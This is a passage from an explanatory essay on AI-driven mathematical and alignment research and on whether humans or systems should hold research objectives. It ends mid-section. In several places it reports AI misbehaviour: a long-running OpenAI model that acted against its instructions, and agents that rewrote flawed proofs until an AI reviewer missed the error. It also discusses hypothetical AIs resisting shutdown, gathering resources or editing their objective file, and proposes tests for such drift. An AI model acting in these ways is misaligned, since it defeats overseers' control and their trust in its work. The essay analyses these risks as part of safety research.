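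Zheng and colleagues had to skip the co-mathematician's opening conversation to test it on a benchmark, and instead gave it a single fixed goal, "solve the problem". It solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a record at the time, while the model it was built on scored 19%. The result is good evidence that the system organises its agents well, but it doesn't measure how well the system helps people choose a question.

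### Ten problems for automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which people chose the problems and agents chose the methods. The researchers picked ten alignment failures, which are ways in which a model behaves differently from how its developers want. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and power seeking. The researchers wanted failures that were widely studied and that a model might plausibly show in everyday use. They also needed benchmarks on which the models they planned to improve could still do better.

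For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small model for about 30 minutes, and post the score where the other agents could see it. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, with a score for each:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model improves from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is the nth root of their product for n benchmarks. With fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.57, but the geometric mean is only 0.4. A method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest ones. The evaluator also rejected any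 method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures, and the top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method for deception closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers' best. On the seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea.

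The 28 human researchers had a different task, however. They had up to eight hours to develop their ideas but never got to see a score and try again. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. Some of the human ideas scored zero because they damaged the model's general abilities, which the researchers might have fixed on a second attempt. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison for these reasons. They add that their participants may not represent the strongest researchers in the field.

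They also ran a more controlled test of human guidance. In 30 runs, the agents had to start with a method a person had proposed, though they could abandon it after a fair trial. In another 30, the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well. A researcher's suggestion seems to add little when agents can read the literature and test many methods against a score. But people had chosen the failures and benchmarks for both groups, so the test can't show how well agents would choose them.

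The agents also explored less widely than might be expected from the number of attempts. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, taken from an influential earlier paper. When an AI judge rejected ideas that weren't novel enough, the agents found methods that did at least as well on the main score but had mixed results on a broader audit.

### The companies' own measures

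On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the company means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system doesn't have to choose a problem, because someone else has already defined the task.

OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Three days an agent spends on a failed experiment count as much as three days that lead to a discovery. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. As the number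 of experiments grows, it becomes more important to choose well which ones to run and which results to follow up. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Anthropic's main figure, which it reported in September, is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic calls this level of autonomy AL4, which means that Claude leads the work while people supervise it. The figure doesn't show what share of the research questions Claude chose, because a person could assign a question and leave Claude to plan and run the experiments. It must also depend on how the company divides its work into pieces and decides who led each one, and Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings.

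Anthropic has also measured something closer to research judgment, the choice of the next step in a research session. gentic.news reports that its best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests real progress at revising a plan, but choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than choosing a research question. According to the same summary, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

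All of these figures come from companies that sell the models, and outsiders can't check them without seeing the underlying work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. If so, everyone else has to rely on how the companies define and count their own research.

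### Why choosing is harder to train than solving

A model learns to solve problems by making many attempts and quickly finding out which ones succeeded. To learn to choose problems this way, it would need to know how each chosen problem turned out, which takes much longer. The agents in Chen's study could test a method after about half an hour of training. The experiments in Wang's records took an average of 65 hours each on a high-end chip. Si's team needed about 4,400 hours of expert work to learn how 43 ideas turned out, and citations can take years to accumulate. People also rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen a different problem, which means much of the information a model would need doesn't exist.

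Experts may disagree about the value of a result even after it is established. Two mathematicians can accept the same proof but reasonably differ on whether the theorem is important. Tong and colleagues avoid this problem by using the combined judgment of everyone who cites a paper. This gives the model a clear target but also trains it to favor what the research community already values.

Training a model on a measurable result can also make its ideas too cautious. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposed ideas for improving language models, ran the experiments automatically, and learned from the scores. Training raised the average score of the model's ideas but not the best score, because the model settled on simple ones.

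An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a simple idea always gives a gain of 1, while an ambitious one gives a gain of 10 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing. The ambitious idea gives an average gain of only 0.5, so a model rewarded for each idea separately learns to propose the simple one. But a laboratory that tries twenty different ambitious ideas and keeps the best has a 64% chance of a gain of 10. In the same project, an evolutionary search that used the results to look for better ideas cut the time for a standard training task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. Automatic feedback can therefore help find good ideas, but how the system uses it matters a great deal.

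The measure can also miss what people care about. In Chen's study, the models scored lower on following instructions under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The methods still passed because the test was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the drops. Zheng and colleagues found that agents that have to satisfy an AI reviewer occasionally rewrite a flawed proof until the reviewer can no longer find the error.

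A system that needs a score will also favour problems that already have one. Epoch AI's broader list of open problems includes only those whose solutions a computer can check, and Chen's team chose failures with established benchmarks. They warn that some failures that could become dangerous in more capable models may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Someone would have to notice such a failure and decide that it was worth measuring before the team's agents had anything to optimise.

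## Is a solved problem worth as much when no person pursued it?

In mathematics, people can roughly measure progress by counting how many listed open problems now have proofs, but mathematicians disagree about what this count is worth. Some value research mainly for true answers and their uses. Others see problems as a way to gain understanding, develop new methods and train people, and think a proof is worth much less if nobody learned anything from finding it.

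### What an answer is worth by itself

An answer can help people who don't understand its proof. Number theorists have shown that many statements about primes follow from the Riemann hypothesis. If Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis is correct, those statements are true, even if it takes years before anyone can explain why the proof works.

Practical uses are harder to find. OpenAI's October manuscripts include a claimed result on matrix multiplication, which takes up a large share of the world's computing. The method taught in school multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n³ steps, and the new method would take about n^2.25. For n = 10,000, that would be a billion steps instead of a trillion. But the formula leaves out a constant factor, which may be so large that the new method is faster only for matrices far bigger than anyone uses. According to a summary in Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*,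 nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice. The post also includes a list of possible applications of the release, from fusion research to safety checks on self-driving cars, but an AI system wrote that list, so it is weak evidence.

### The medallists' argument

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration against the race to solve famous problems. Tao, who was one of them, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

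1. Mathematicians aim to understand shapes, numbers and natural phenomena. Over generations they have built up ideas and methods that science and technology also depend on.
2. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because people needed new ideas to find one.
3. Other people then absorbed the insight through talks, discussions and simplifications, until it reached the textbooks. Mathematicians also gave students problems in order to develop their skills. All of this takes time and human contact.
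4. AI systems can now produce the solution without the rest, so solved problems no longer show how much people have understood.
5. AI companies solve problems as a benchmark. They often announce results in a rush, before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work.
6. The companies' push therefore harms mathematics, and their goals and those of mathematicians are "severely misaligned".

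The opening claim is about values, so no experiment could settle it. The claims about AI are easier to check, and the errors and unread manuscripts of October support them. But this evidence shows only that the number of proofs has become a poor measure of progress. It doesn't show that the proofs do harm, because a proof that teaches nobody anything could sit unread. To show harm, the medallists need their further claim that mass-produced solutions "could destroy fertile ground". They present this as a danger and give no examples of a field where it has happened. They also accept that AI could speed up genuine understanding, depending on what the people who control it decide.

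In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao described how the damage might happen. His slides, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), contrast the long era of "proof scarcity" with a new one of "proof abundance". He argues that AI companies concentrated on mathematics because computers can check proofs, proving theorems doesn't require a laboratory, and much good mathematical writing is available as data. While proofs were scarce, solving problems was a fairly accurate proxy for deeper goals. According to The Indian Express, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide exploration without being its destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution, and a machine that reaches the solution too quickly may stop people from trying other approaches.

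Tao's slides also give a reason to worry less, since most problems at the frontier remain unsolved and new ones will never run out. When a problem that guided researchers is solved, they can turn to another. But a new problem can't easily replace one that a whole field has worked towards for decades.

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics came a few months earlier and places more demands on mathematicians. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the declaration calls on researchers to disclose their use of AI, respect authors' rights and take responsibility for their results. More than 3,000 mathematicians have signed it. Harris (2026), one of its co-authors, wants to preserve the discipline's autonomy. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, he worries that industry publicity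 gives outsiders a distorted picture of what mathematics is for. The people who fund mathematics might adopt that picture, which could affect research even if every AI proof were well written.

### Gowers and Nguyen reply

Gowers agrees with the medallists that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the claim that two cubes never add up to a cube. He wrote down cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences of those:

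- 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- 7, 19, 37, 61
- 12, 18, 24
- 6, 6

He found that repeatedly taking the differences between consecutive nth powers always ends in a constant row of n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but he understood difference sequences much better when a teacher later covered them.

He still didn't sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, objects that mathematicians vary. Some want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others want to solve problems and need understanding for that. He doesn't want to tell the second group, which includes himself, that their temperament is wrong. (He discloses that OpenAI gives him free and early access to its models but has never paid him.)

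His objection weakens the claim that solving problems is only a proxy, but it doesn't mean a problem-solver should welcome AI proofs. Someone who wants to know whether a conjecture is true gets what they wanted when a machine proves it, but someone who wants to prove it themselves has lost the chance. Gowers seems to feel both the satisfaction and the loss. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Pro solved two problems he had spent considerable time on, each on its first attempt. He was glad to see them solved but compared the experience to having the rug pulled out from under his feet. His larger fear, close to that of the medallists, is that if fewer people spend years becoming experts, the literature could grow enormously while no human community understands it.

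Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that symbolic calculation, algorithms and computer-assisted proofs have already changed what counts as understanding. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested. In his view, building on a machine's verified proof only extends this practice.

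Nguyen is right that nobody should require one person to understand everything. But somebody understood each part of the classification when its human authors wrote it, whereas it is possible that nobody has ever understood any part of a machine's proof.

He also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and compares famous problems to finding longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge. GPS now does it, and nobody misses the old difficulty. The comparison works if mathematicians want answers the way sailors want positions, which is the point in dispute. Engineers also still need to understand GPS, even though sailors don't.

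People who care only about uses may need those engineers too. ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来* reports that in a talk on 16 October, Tao warned about handing AI problems in power grids, air traffic control and drug development. A solution can be correct in the mathematical model and still be useless or dangerous because the model left something out, so somebody has to understand the problem well enough to notice the omission. Tao thinks pure mathematics carries less of this risk, since people can check proofs formally.

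### A proof that people could use

Sundararajan told The Indian Express that a result gives other researchers intuition, techniques and new perspectives as well as the statement itself. By this standard, the unit distance counterexample was valuable, even though OpenAI's staff had only been testing a model on a list of problems.

People can state one of the proof's ideas in a few words. To improve on Erdős's grid, the model kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at every step. The more natural approach is to pick one richer number system and take ever larger pieces of it, but Will Sawin explains in The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* that this just leads back to Erdős's bound. In the companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians trace the proof's main ingredients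 to earlier human work.

About a week later, people adapted the technique to disprove the sum-product conjecture, as the mathematician Trefor Bazett points out in *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning*, an article reposted by kolaking. The conjecture compares the number of different sums we get from pairs in a set of numbers with the number of different products.

| Set | Different sums | Different products |
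|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 10 | 7 |

Four numbers can give at most 10 different sums and 10 different products when paired, counting each number paired with itself. Evenly spaced numbers have few sums, and numbers that each double the one before have few products, but it is hard to find a set with few of both. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that for a large set of n numbers, at least one of the two counts must be close to n². The new construction disproves the conjecture.

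A proof that no person had pursued therefore gave people a method, and they chose where to use it next. Similarly, Tao, Lichtman and others used the main idea of Price's result on primitive sets to settle another conjecture. These cases are evidence that AI proofs can lead to further mathematics. They also fit the medallists' view that such ideas need "willing mathematicians" to develop them. Nine experts studied the unit distance proof before most people had heard of it.

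The model also probably did not cut short much human exploration here. The best upper bound had not improved since 1984. Thomas Bloom writes that a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, expect Erdős to be wrong, think of applying his construction in other number systems, and know the specialised theory of those systems. Few people are likely to have been doing all of this.

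People have learned less from other proofs so far. OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper contains little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, said in the article that dropping someone on the summit of Mount Everest is very different from climbing it.

Even a clearly written proof needs readers. Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng* reports Tao as saying that AI has solved about a dozen problems in his field but that he hasn't had time to read all the proofs. The unit distance proof had nine expert readers. Giving each of the 372 families in OpenAI's October release as many would take 3,348 people if nobody read more than one. Some of the manuscripts may contain ideas as useful as the one behind the sum-product result, but nobody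 will know until someone reads them. There is no count of how many AI proofs have led to further human work, so we can't tell from the two successes how common this is.

### Can students learn on problems a machine can solve?

In all the published collaborations, people relied on skills they had learned by solving problems. Aaronson and Ryu could judge GPT-5's ideas for themselves, while Price needed Tao and others to tell him what his result meant. If students stop learning to solve problems, it is unclear who will choose the problems in thirty years.

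A good problem for a doctoral student is unsolved, so that she can publish the answer, and easy enough for her to finish. Models are now good at this kind of problem, and *Understanding AI* reports concern among mathematicians that research skills will become harder to teach as a result. Vamsi Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told *The Indian Express* that OpenAI's model had already "solved entire research programmes", and that this hurt young researchers who had little time to adapt.

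Gowers's childhood attempt suggests that students don't always need open problems. Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers learned from trying it because he didn't know the proof. A doctoral student could learn a great deal in the same way. But she would have no publication at the end, which would make three years of work harder to justify, and she would get no practice in deciding whether to continue when nobody knows if the question has a reachable answer. She could also ask a model for the proof whenever she got stuck.

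There is little evidence on what happens to such a student. Hindustan Times cites a 2011 study by Betsy Sparrow and colleagues, which found that search engines had become a kind of external memory. That finding is about remembering facts, and it doesn't show that people who get proofs from a model become worse at judging which questions are worth asking. To find out, researchers would have to follow students for years, and models have been able to produce publishable proofs for only about a year. For now, the claim that the next generation will be unable to set research goals is a conjecture based on experienced mathematicians' accounts of how they learned.

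The hopeful prediction is a conjecture too. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and signed the declaration, told Understanding AI that mathematicians will invent theories and leave the technical details to AI, and will keep redefining what counts as a detail. Similarly, computers took over calculation without putting mathematicians out of work. But Deng's division of labour only works if people can learn to invent good theories without working through the details, and nobody has trained a whole generation that way.

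At Harvard in November, Tao advised students to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose. FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* reports that he hands most of his coding and literature search to AI and does the mathematics himself. This is easier for Tao than for a student, who has to decide which skills to keep before she has them. Bumiller's *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* reports that Tao and others also want more human-centred training and stronger oral defences. A student who has to answer questions without AI can't easily pass off a model's output as her own understanding.

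### Doing more with a model

Many of the mathematicians Understanding AI interviewed in July were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a doctoral student at Brandeis, pays $200 a month for Codex. He used to have to work through a 500-page textbook to tell whether an unfamiliar field was useful to him, but now a model can point him to the relevant results. "I want it just to work on my ideas," he said. When he asks for a proof, he already has a picture of the project and the methods, and he tells the model which papers to read.

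Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that he says would once have taken weeks. The Decoder quotes him as feeling more like a conductor than the whole orchestra. Charles Fefferman thinks AI could free mathematicians to try risky directions because failed attempts would take much less time, according to Znews' *Toán học đã bị AI thay đổi mãi mãi*.

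Mathematicians mostly learn about a method from a few cases, much as doctors once learned from individual patients. Tao imagines using AI to apply one method to a thousand problems and see where it works, which would otherwise take "a thousand grad students". Mathematicians could learn about the method even from the failures.

The personal reports are believable but limited. Neckrasov and Saha mainly describe faster work, which may or may not lead them to harder questions, and Fefferman and Tao describe what could happen. All four learned mathematics before these models existed. For some people, the speed takes away part of what they valued. Znews reports that John Urschel of MIT used AI on problems about Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving systems of equations, and got correct answers but none of the excitement of discovery.

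### Giving credit for explanations

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose response appeared alongside Nguyen's, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results. He complains that they say nothing about universities and journals, which have long rewarded people for producing papers. He writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being so good at producing it.

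Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* (2026) that mathematicians define what a "motivated explanation" is and give new ones the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. A person who made the Navier–Stokes proof comprehensible could then build a career on that work, although a machine had solved the problem. Stange and Harriss (2026), in *Illustration beyond Proof*, similarly point to mathematical illustration as research that goes beyond writing proofs.

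Explanations would be harder to judge than proofs. Mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a proof is correct, which is much of the reason proofs became the standard, but a specialist and a student may want very different explanations. Models may also get better at writing explanations. Tao said in November that AI still can't write a good textbook, but a hiring committee that rewards explanations would have to plan for when AI can.

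## Does it matter for safety whether a person or the system holds the objective?

AI safety researchers have long worried about a capable system that pursues an aim of its own for months or years. Such a system would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off or changing its aim. If models can do valuable research in separate runs, with a person deciding what each run is for, people could get much of the benefit without building such a system. Both this argument and the best-known objections to it predate reasoning models. The collaborations since 2025 provide limited evidence for each side.

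### Tasks that end

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI could be a collection of services, each of which performs a task and finishes, rather than a single agent with goals. One service would be developing new services. His favourite example is a translation system, which might know a great deal about history, psychology and engineering, and translate better because of it. But its job is to turn one text into another, and nothing it did afterwards would improve the translation.

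Drexler was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that very different final goals lead to the same subgoals. Whatever an agent wants to achieve in the distant future, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes more capable and controls more resources. Drexler points out that this holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system with an hour to finish a task would waste time by securing resources for next year, so training that rewards both quality and efficiency should discourage such behaviour. He also uses Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, which would mean that a very intelligent system can have a limited goal.

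The limit has to apply to time and resources as well as to the subject. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that even the goal of playing the best possible chess could lead a machine to turn everything it can reach into chess-playing hardware. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" presents the same difficulty, because the instruction is narrow but more computers would always help. "Work on this for three hours and report what you found" is much safer, provided something outside the model enforces the time limit.

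In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that the goal of curing cancer doesn't by itself rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that even for research this broad, nobody needs to give one agent the whole goal. Some systems could model cells and others could design experiments or compare funding proposals, while people oversee the clinical work, as the law already requires.

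Drexler distinguishes three things people can do in such a project. Participation means doing some of the work, which may slow it down. Guidance means setting the objectives and judging the results, and monitoring means watching for signs of trouble. Our imagined mathematician was guiding the project when she stopped asking for slow networks and asked for a better upper bound. Drexler thinks people can keep guidance and monitoring even if machines do everything else, because neither has to slow the work down.

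Drexler also expected the components to be fairly specialised, but the same general-purpose models now search the literature, write programs and prove theorems. Their training doesn't confine them to one task, so the prompt, the scaffold and the limits on each run have to. These constraints are weaker than the specialisation he had in mind, since a system trained only to translate can't start doing something else.

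### Leaving the model incomplete

Cyborgism, a 2023 proposal, relies more heavily on the person. The researchers behind it wanted to use language models to speed up AI safety research without making the models more dangerous. They focused on base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or complete tasks. Base models easily lose track of the context in long documents, are unreliable about what is currently true, behave erratically and rarely pursue a goal for long.

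Most developers try to fix these weaknesses. "Cyborgism" argues that fixing them brings dangerous agents closer, because the abilities the models lack are ones an autonomous agent needs. It applies this argument even to an "oracle" that only answers questions, since a good oracle needs to stay on task through many steps of reasoning. It proposes that a person supply the missing abilities instead. Its main example is Loom, a program that displays a model's possible continuations of a text as a branching tree. The user cuts off branches that go wrong and extends promising ones, so the user directs the work. Erratic output then matters less, because a user who looks at twenty branches needs only one good one.

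In the published collaborations, the human's role looks rather like the one cyborgism describes. Ryu quickly dropped most of GPT-5's ideas and developed the ones he liked. But developers had trained the models further by rewarding correct answers, and so, by the standards of cyborgism, had already supplied several of the things base models lack. The collaborations are evidence that a person can hold the aim of a whole project, but they don't show that base models would have been much use to Ryu or Dobriban.

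In 2025 deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed designing an AI system without goals. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that forms theories to explain data and another that uses the theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. If someone asked whether a drug was safe, the system would give the probability that it was, and would have no goal that depended on whether anyone took the drug. The researchers also suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI system's planned action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

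A Scientist AI would suit a researcher who wants to know which of two explanations is better supported, or which experiment would best distinguish them. But it is still a proposal. The models in the published cases learned to complete tasks, so their results are weak evidence of how much research a system like the one Bengio proposes could do.

### Wanting things, seen from the outside

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that models can become good at long projects without acquiring goals. Soares defines "wanting" purely by behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it keeps steering towards it from many starting points and despite many obstacles. For example, people might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples. The definition doesn't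 depend on whether the blender feels anything.

Soares argues that long tasks require this kind of behaviour. Unexpected problems keep disrupting plans, so a system that changes its target after every setback won't reach its original one. When our mathematician's third construction failed, she changed her method but kept her question, and a system that could replace her would have to do the same.

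He adds that the system's target may differ from the one its developers intended. Evolution selected early humans for leaving descendants, but they came to want good food, warmth and friends, and pursuing these usually led to descendants too. The invention of birth control showed that people could pursue what they wanted without leaving descendants. A research system might similarly learn to pursue something that coincided with good research during training. If people noticed only after the system had become very good at overcoming obstacles, their attempt to shut it down would be another obstacle for it to overcome.

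In the Alignment Forum discussion of Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that the post treats two kinds of wanting as one. A model that is good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" may be equally good when someone asks about Y. In that case it counts as wanting whatever the prompt names, and people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about AI risk need a stronger kind of wanting, which people can't control or test. Success at long tasks doesn't by itself show that a model has this stronger kind.

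Defenders of Soares reply that nobody can get a complete plan from a model in advance and then carry it out without the model. A project with ten experiments, each with three possible results, can go in 59,049 ways. Any usable plan has to include "look at the result and think again", and something has to do the thinking. Another participant in the discussion answers that a person can ask the model again after each result. In a six-month project, a person could rate each hour of the model's work by how well it seems to serve the final aim. The model would then learn to do an hour of work that the person approves of, without needing to pursue the six-month outcome. The participant concedes that this training might reduce performance, and nobody in the exchange can say by how much.

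The 2025 papers come close to this arrangement. Dobriban asked GPT-5 hundreds of questions over a few weeks and decided after each answer what to ask next. GPT-5 didn't have to care about the project as a whole, so a long project can succeed even if the model that contributes key steps doesn't want the result. Dobriban did want it, though, and in every one of these cases somebody kept returning to the problem after failures, much as Soares says somebody must. When GPT-5 Pro answered that Lupsasca's black hole equation had only trivial symmetries, the work would have ended after five minutes if he hadn't persisted. The cases therefore show that a person can supply the persistence, but not that research works without it.

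There is some direct evidence that persistence and ability go together. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* treats persistence, dexterity and adaptability as skills that a model needs before it can handle long tasks, and measures them with small artificial tests. One simple test of adaptability correlates at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. The results are preliminary, and the correlation could arise without adaptability causing the higher scores, because better models tend to be better at most things. The tests measure how a model copes with obstacles to a goal it was given, so they don't show whether it has goals that nobody gave it.

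A more telling case is the OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model was designed to work on its own for very long periods. During internal use, it sometimes acted against its instructions while pursuing a user's goal, and OpenAI paused access to it. The quality that made it good at mathematics also made it harder to control, as Soares would predict.

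His further claim, that the system will have a target of its own, has less support. OpenAI describes the unwanted actions as steps towards what the user had asked for. It also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them aligned for longer. A system that loses track of its limits can do serious damage, but it is probably easier to repair than one that pursues a different goal. However, the account is the company's own, and a model with its own goal would have looked the same if that goal happened to agree with the user's.

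Even if Soares is right about persistence, there may be ways to avoid the danger. A later review posted under his article suggests that a system could also want to act with integrity, and that this could take priority when it conflicts with persistence. Developers might find a way to design a system's wants so that they never lead it to turn against people. Or they could keep people involved in long projects rather than build systems that carry them out alone. The published collaborations take this last approach, and its future depends partly on whether anyone will have a reason to abandon it.

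### Does competition push the person out?

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people will turn tool AIs into agents. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which finds the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent finds the best action and then takes it. Since both do the same calculation, Karnofsky thought people could leave out the step of taking the action and be much safer.

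Gwern's economic objection uses Amdahl's law. In a trading system where a human overseer causes half the delay, better software can at most double the speed. The better the software becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person, even if the person sometimes catches a mistake. Human checks may also weaken while the person remains, because people who trust a system stop examining its answers closely.

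Gwern illustrates this with advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the computer did most of the playing, and people added a good deal by choosing among its suggestions. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The main job left for people was preparing openings.

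The other objection is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that adapts to early results can often stop sooner than one with a fixed design. Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, because an agent can always choose only to answer questions, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also defines success by the agent's own objective. An agent that is better at reaching the wrong objective is worse for its users, which is the possibility the safety argument was about.

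Drexler thinks competition will remove people from quick decisions but not from strategic ones. Missile defence leaves no time to consult anyone. Quality matters more than speed when choosing a strategy, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, so a person can pick from them without losing much.

In research, it can make sense to leave some decisions to a person and others to the system. Suppose a mathematician takes two hours to choose a problem and the software works on it for 88 hours. Removing her saves about 2% of the time, which is hardly worth the risk of a worse choice. If the software needs only ten minutes, her two hours are 92% of the total, and removing her makes the process thirteen times faster. She also can't make every small decision in a large run. If each of 10,000 agents needed one minute of her attention per hour, every hour of their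 work would require 167 hours of hers. People have therefore already handed over most of the decisions inside a run, such as which lemma to try next, but have kept the choice of problem.

Chess may also be a misleading guide to that choice. A chess program gets feedback on its decisions by the end of each game, and it can play millions of games. As the experiments on research ideas showed, feedback on a choice of problem is slow, expensive and often disputed, so human judgment should stay valuable for longer here than it did in chess. A company that measures output by the number of results could still replace that judgment before machines match it, because the company may not notice that it has started choosing worse problems.

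*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says that companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. It also argues that developers can't keep a model docile just by wanting it to be, since training for effectiveness tends to produce more driven behaviour. OpenAI's long-running model fits that description, although the company reduced the unwanted behaviour after observing it.

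### Persistence in a scaffold

Mishra-Sharma's scaffold kept his project going for days, and OpenAI's thousands of Navier–Stokes agents worked for about as long. By Soares's definition, each system as a whole wanted something, because it kept working towards a result despite many failures. This doesn't mean that the model inside the system wanted anything.

A developer could test this by changing the objective in the file halfway through a run. If the agents take up the new aim as readily as the old one, the aim came from the file. If they drift back to the old aim, or edit the file to restore it, the model has some tendency to pursue that aim beyond its current instructions. The developer could also tell the agents to stop just as a promising approach begins to work, and see whether they do. It would be more informative to run both tests on ordinary aims and on aims close to what the model's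 training involved, since a learned goal should show up more strongly with aims close to training.

Keeping the aim in a file helps with safety because people can read, correct or delete it. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion argues that the agents of 2023 therefore posed little risk from hidden goals. Engineers had built the part that kept the system working toward its aim, and the language model, which nobody fully understood, only answered the next question. The participant warns that this would change if reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, came to supply most of an agent's ability.

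OpenAI's long-running model got some of its persistence from a loop that told it to continue, and some from OpenAI designing the model itself for long autonomous work. Such a model can still receive its aim from a prompt, because a model could learn to persist at any task without preferring one task to another. That would be less worrying than a model with its own research programme. But it would also be less safe than the models of 2025, which mostly stopped when they ran out of ideas, because it would be better at carrying out mistaken instructions.

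The file may also be a poor guide to what the system is doing, because an agent can misread it or write notes that leave out the real reason for a decision. Several people in the discussion agree that the outlook is fairly good if a model's visible reasoning matches whatever drives its actions. They disagree about whether it will still match after heavier training. While this remains uncertain, reading the notes is a useful check, but people should also compare them with what the agents did.

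Finally, a scaffold can turn a bounded task into an unbounded one. Mishra-Sharma's loop sent Claude back to work up to twenty times. Without that limit, each run would still have ended, but the series of runs might never have ended. Drexler's argument about tasks that finish applies to the whole series, so it depends on someone remembering to set a limit.

### When the scaffold also chooses the problems

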